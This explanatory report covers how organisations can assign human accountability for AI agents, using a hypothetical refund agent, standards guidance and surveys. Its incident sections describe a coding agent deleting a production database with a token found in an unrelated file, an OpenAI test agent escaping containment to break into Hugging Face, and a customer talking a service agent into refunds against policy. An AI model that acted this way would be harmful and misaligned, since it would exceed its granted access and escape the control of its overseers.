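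Organisations often record assignments like these in a RACI chart, named after its four labels. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person answers for the result. People marked "consulted" give their views before a decision, and people marked "informed" hear about it afterwards. "Responsible" has a narrower meaning here than in the OECD's definition, which concerns who caused an outcome.

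| Decision | Chief operating officer | Head of returns | Lead engineer | Engineers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the £150 limit | Informed | Accountable | Consulted | Responsible | Consulted |
| Release new instructions | Informed | Consulted | Accountable | Responsible | Informed |

The chart is most useful for showing who has a say before a decision. Lowering the £150 limit would send more cases to the reviewers, so they should be able to object beforehand. The chart also shows which rows have no accountable person or more than one. RockCyber, a consultancy, says the failure it sees most often is a nine-person governance committee with no single accountable person.

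An organisation has to check that each person has the information, time, skill and authority to make a decision before it fills in the chart, because the chart cannot show whether the accountable person is capable of making it. The retailer could complete its chart by marking the head of returns as accountable for payment access, even though she doesn't understand payment keys.

### Logs that lead back to a person

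IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If every agent at the retailer shared one computer account, the log would show that "refund-service" paid £42 but not which agent paid it or who had allowed it. The organisation should also record whether the agent was acting independently or on behalf of a particular user, and keep a central list of all its agents and their permissions.

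An entry that names only a department is too vague for the retailer's purposes. A better entry would show that the agent paid £42 at 02:14 under version 31 of its instructions, which the lead engineer released. It would also show that the head of returns had set the £150 limit, the head of security had issued the payment key, and no reviewer had seen the claim. An investigator would then need only a few minutes to find the right people to question.

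IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems were mostly built for individual people. They work poorly when an agent acts for several users with different permissions, or creates other agents to do parts of its work. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers a partial answer by recommending an authorisation profile for each deployed agent, so that others can audit the decisions people delegate to it.

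IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, goes further with its own payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and adds an entry to a tamper-proof log. The credential covers only one payroll cycle, so the director has to review the permissions every month. However, if she sets the transfer limit too high, the hardware will still allow transfers up to that limit.

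The agent should not be the only source of evidence about its own work. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that whatever proposes an action should not also be its only approver and auditor. He observes that an agent has no career or reputation to lose, so the consequences of its actions fall on people and institutions. The threat of liability therefore has to lead to controls that work before the agent acts. At the retailer, the payment software could enforce the limit and keep the log, since the agent cannot alter either.

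### Escalation, refusal and changes of staff

An escalation route needs a named contact, a deadline for responding and a next step if nobody answers. The retailer's route had none of these, so when the refund agent started refunding worn clothes on a Saturday, nobody acted on the clerk's report until Monday. The retailer could give clerks the number of the engineer on call and have the system ring the lead engineer if the call goes unanswered for ten minutes.

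People also need to be able to refuse without being punished. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, includes a control on reporting concerns, which ISMS.online's *Is Reporting AI Concerns Optional* presents as a test of whether an organisation is serious about safety. But reporting a concern is weaker than refusing, because a reviewer might report that a batch of claims looks fraudulent and still have to approve it.

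A stronger rule would let her refusal stand until someone more senior overrules it in writing and becomes accountable for the payment. A manager who wants to hurry a doubtful claim through may then look at the photographs first. The retailer would also have to ignore justified refusals when it calculates bonuses, or reviewers would learn not to make them.

Assignments go out of date when the system or its staff change. IMDA advises organisations to define which changes trigger a review, because a change to one agent can affect others connected to it. A new model should trigger a review at the retailer, since reviewers trained to spot the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

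A new role-holder should also trigger a review. If the head of returns leaves, her successor inherits a £150 limit without knowing the reason for it. The chief operating officer could answer for it until the successor has read a sample of refusals and confirmed or changed the limit. The head of security should also cancel any keys and standing permissions the former head of returns held.

### What NIST and ISO ask for

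NIST, the US standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", organisations should document roles and lines of communication and make them clear to staff. Executive leadership should take responsibility for decisions about AI risks, and policies should distinguish between the people who work with AI systems and the people who oversee those systems. Under "manage", organisations should assign responsibility for switching off a system that does not behave as intended.

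RockCyber reads NIST's framework as telling organisations to make one executive accountable for the outcome. That goes further than the text, since "executive leadership" could be several people. NIST also says its suggested actions are not a checklist, so an organisation has to work out for itself who should make each decision.

ISO/IEC 42001 is more formal, and auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. India adopted the 2023 text unchanged as a national standard in 2024, and CEN's *Information technology* (2026) brought it into the European system. Under clause 5.3, top management must assign roles and tell people about them. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, explains that two assignments are compulsory: making sure that the organisation's AI management system meets the standard, and reporting on its performance to top management.

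Both assignments concern the management system, which is the set of policies and checks around a company's AI. The retailer could make both and still have nobody with permission to stop the refund agent at night. The standard also does not require a dedicated AI executive, according to *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), a report by BSI, the British standards body. A company can assign decisions one by one under the standard, but a certificate does not prove that it has done so.

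### PwC Singapore's report-drafting agents

PwC Singapore's allocation of responsibilities for its report-drafting system, which it shared with IMDA, is a good example to check against the seven decisions. The system uses three agents, working mainly in sequence, to find information and produce a draft in seconds. The use-case owner approves the use and must ensure suitable human oversight. The allocation also assigns clear owners for releasing changes and approving each draft.

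The allocation is less clear about access. The technology risk team advises on access rights and the builders configure the tools, but the published description does not specify who decides if they disagree. It doesn't name anyone who can stop the system, or anyone who must correct a report that colleagues have already used. It also doesn't specify who gives the specialists time to check the drafts, and an agent that drafts in seconds could easily produce more text than they can verify.

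IMDA says the example covers only this use, within PwC's wider governance framework, so other documents may fill these gaps. The stakes are also lower than for refunds, because a bad draft does little harm until somebody relies on it. If PwC let the agents send reports directly to clients, it would need to specify clearly who can stop them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's main database. The company's founder gave his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). An employee of Railway, which hosted the database, gave Railway's account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

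The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed to match. It looked for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. In nine seconds, it used the token to delete a Railway storage volume that held the live database and its backups.

The next morning, rental firms had customers at their counters and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

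The decision to grant access most clearly lacked a capable owner. Crane had the authority to create the token, which he made to add and remove web domains, but he says he did not know that it could also delete live data.

The two companies disagree about why. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but concedes that the token-creation process did not make the choice obvious. On either account, Railway was in the best position to supply the missing information, and a plain warning on the screen might have been enough.

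Nobody approved the deletion. Crane says the agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless a user asked, but an instruction cannot stop an agent that fails to follow it. IMDA similarly prefers access controls to written instructions for high-risk actions. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API deleted data at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

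When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. He called this a confession, but the agent is not accountable in Bovens's sense because it faces no consequences. Its explanation may also be inaccurate, as IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

Recovery depended on Railway, and PocketOS had no reliable way to reach someone there who could arrange it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. Most of the disruption therefore seems to have come from the wait to reach someone who could arrange the recovery.

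PocketOS shares some of the blame. Its staff could not have looked up what the token allowed, but Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so they could have known to keep a recent copy elsewhere.

Access was also central to a disruption at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had an operator's permissions and no mandatory peer review, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon denied that AI was to blame and said that a misconfigured role had briefly disrupted one service in one region. The accounts conflict over whether the tool was to blame, but both describe permissions that were too broad. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts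 as a peer.

Such losses continued in October, when an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's entire upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

### How many organisations have clear owners?

The professional association ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. It asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm in their organisation.

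| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The board or executives | 28% |
| The chief information or technology officer | 18% |
| The chief information security officer | 13% |
| Don't know | 20% |

People knew even less about how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. More than half (56%) did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 36% said humans approved most AI actions beforehand.

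Respondents answered as individuals, so a company may have a clear owner whom the respondent has never heard of. This is a weaker explanation when respondents don't know who is responsible for stopping a system, because many of them do work that would involve them in an emergency. If the security staff cannot name the owner, that person may not hear about an incident in time.

BSI found in a 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries that 24% had an AI governance programme (34% for large companies and 16% for small and medium-sized ones). BSI also cites the AI Company Data Initiative's study of 3,000 companies, in which 40% had a board or committee overseeing AI but only 12% had policies on human oversight of AI systems. On those figures, oversight at the top is much more common than rules for the people who work with the systems.

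Both sponsors have an interest in finding a gap, because ISACA sells AI courses and credentials and BSI sells training and other services based on ISO/IEC 42001. But BSI reports little evidence that any one model of AI governance consistently outperforms the others, a finding that does not promote any particular structure. None of these figures shows whether the people named could make the decisions assigned to them.

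### Agents do not follow the chart

An important objection to charts is that, as IMDA itself notes, traditional assignments of responsibility depend on fixed workflows, whereas an agent may choose its steps as it goes.

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No chart could have assigned an owner to each action. However, DeBardeleben points out that people had told the system to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI could have named an owner for each of these three decisions before the test began.

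The list of decisions therefore works better for unpredictable agents than a list of their steps would. It works less well when an agent's behaviour changes without anyone making a decision. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a customer who persuaded an AI customer service agent to grant a refund against company policy and then left a glowing review. The agent began to approve refunds more freely. Amla does not name the company, and Kyndryl sells AI governance services, so the case is only an illustration.

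The retailer can deal with this by requiring someone to decide whether to accept a change in the agent's behaviour. If the agent went from approving 80% of claims to 90%, it would pay about 400 more refunds a day. The retailer could set an alert at 85% and require the head of returns to either accept the change in writing or have the engineers reverse it. She would then be accountable for the new approval rate even though she never asked for it.

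Accountability is harder to assign when agents work in combination. The refund agent and a marketing agent might each work well alone but together offer vouchers to people making fraudulent claims. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD deals with part of this problem by keeping agents that come with outside software inside their own platforms by default. Suppliers may have tested the agents there, but not across platforms. A company can likewise keep two systems separate whenever nobody can answer for what they do together, though it will lose some useful automation.

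### When paperwork replaces control

The other objection is that a company can complete all the paperwork without gaining any control over its AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires "intensive documentation", according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The documents include a signed AI policy, an assignment of roles, risk and impact assessments, and a statement explaining why the company included or excluded each control in one of the standard's annexes. A company could produce all of these without checking whether the on-call engineer can log in from home.

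ISACA's poll suggests that this is a real danger. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 56% of respondents did not know how long a shutdown would take, while 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for one. Some respondents evidently knew whether a process existed but not how long it would take. A cybersecurity commentator quoted by ISACA says that an incident requires clear ownership, authority to decide and tested procedures as well as a policy.

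The retailer still needs paperwork, because an engineer who stops the agent at night may later have to prove that she was allowed to. It can run drills to check whether the documents match what happens in practice. On a Sunday night, a manager could report an invented fault to a clerk and time how long the agent takes to stop. If the clerk calls a number that nobody answers, the retailer has to change the rota, even if an auditor approved the chart the week before. An auditor could also pick a refund from last month and try to name everyone whose decisions allowed it.
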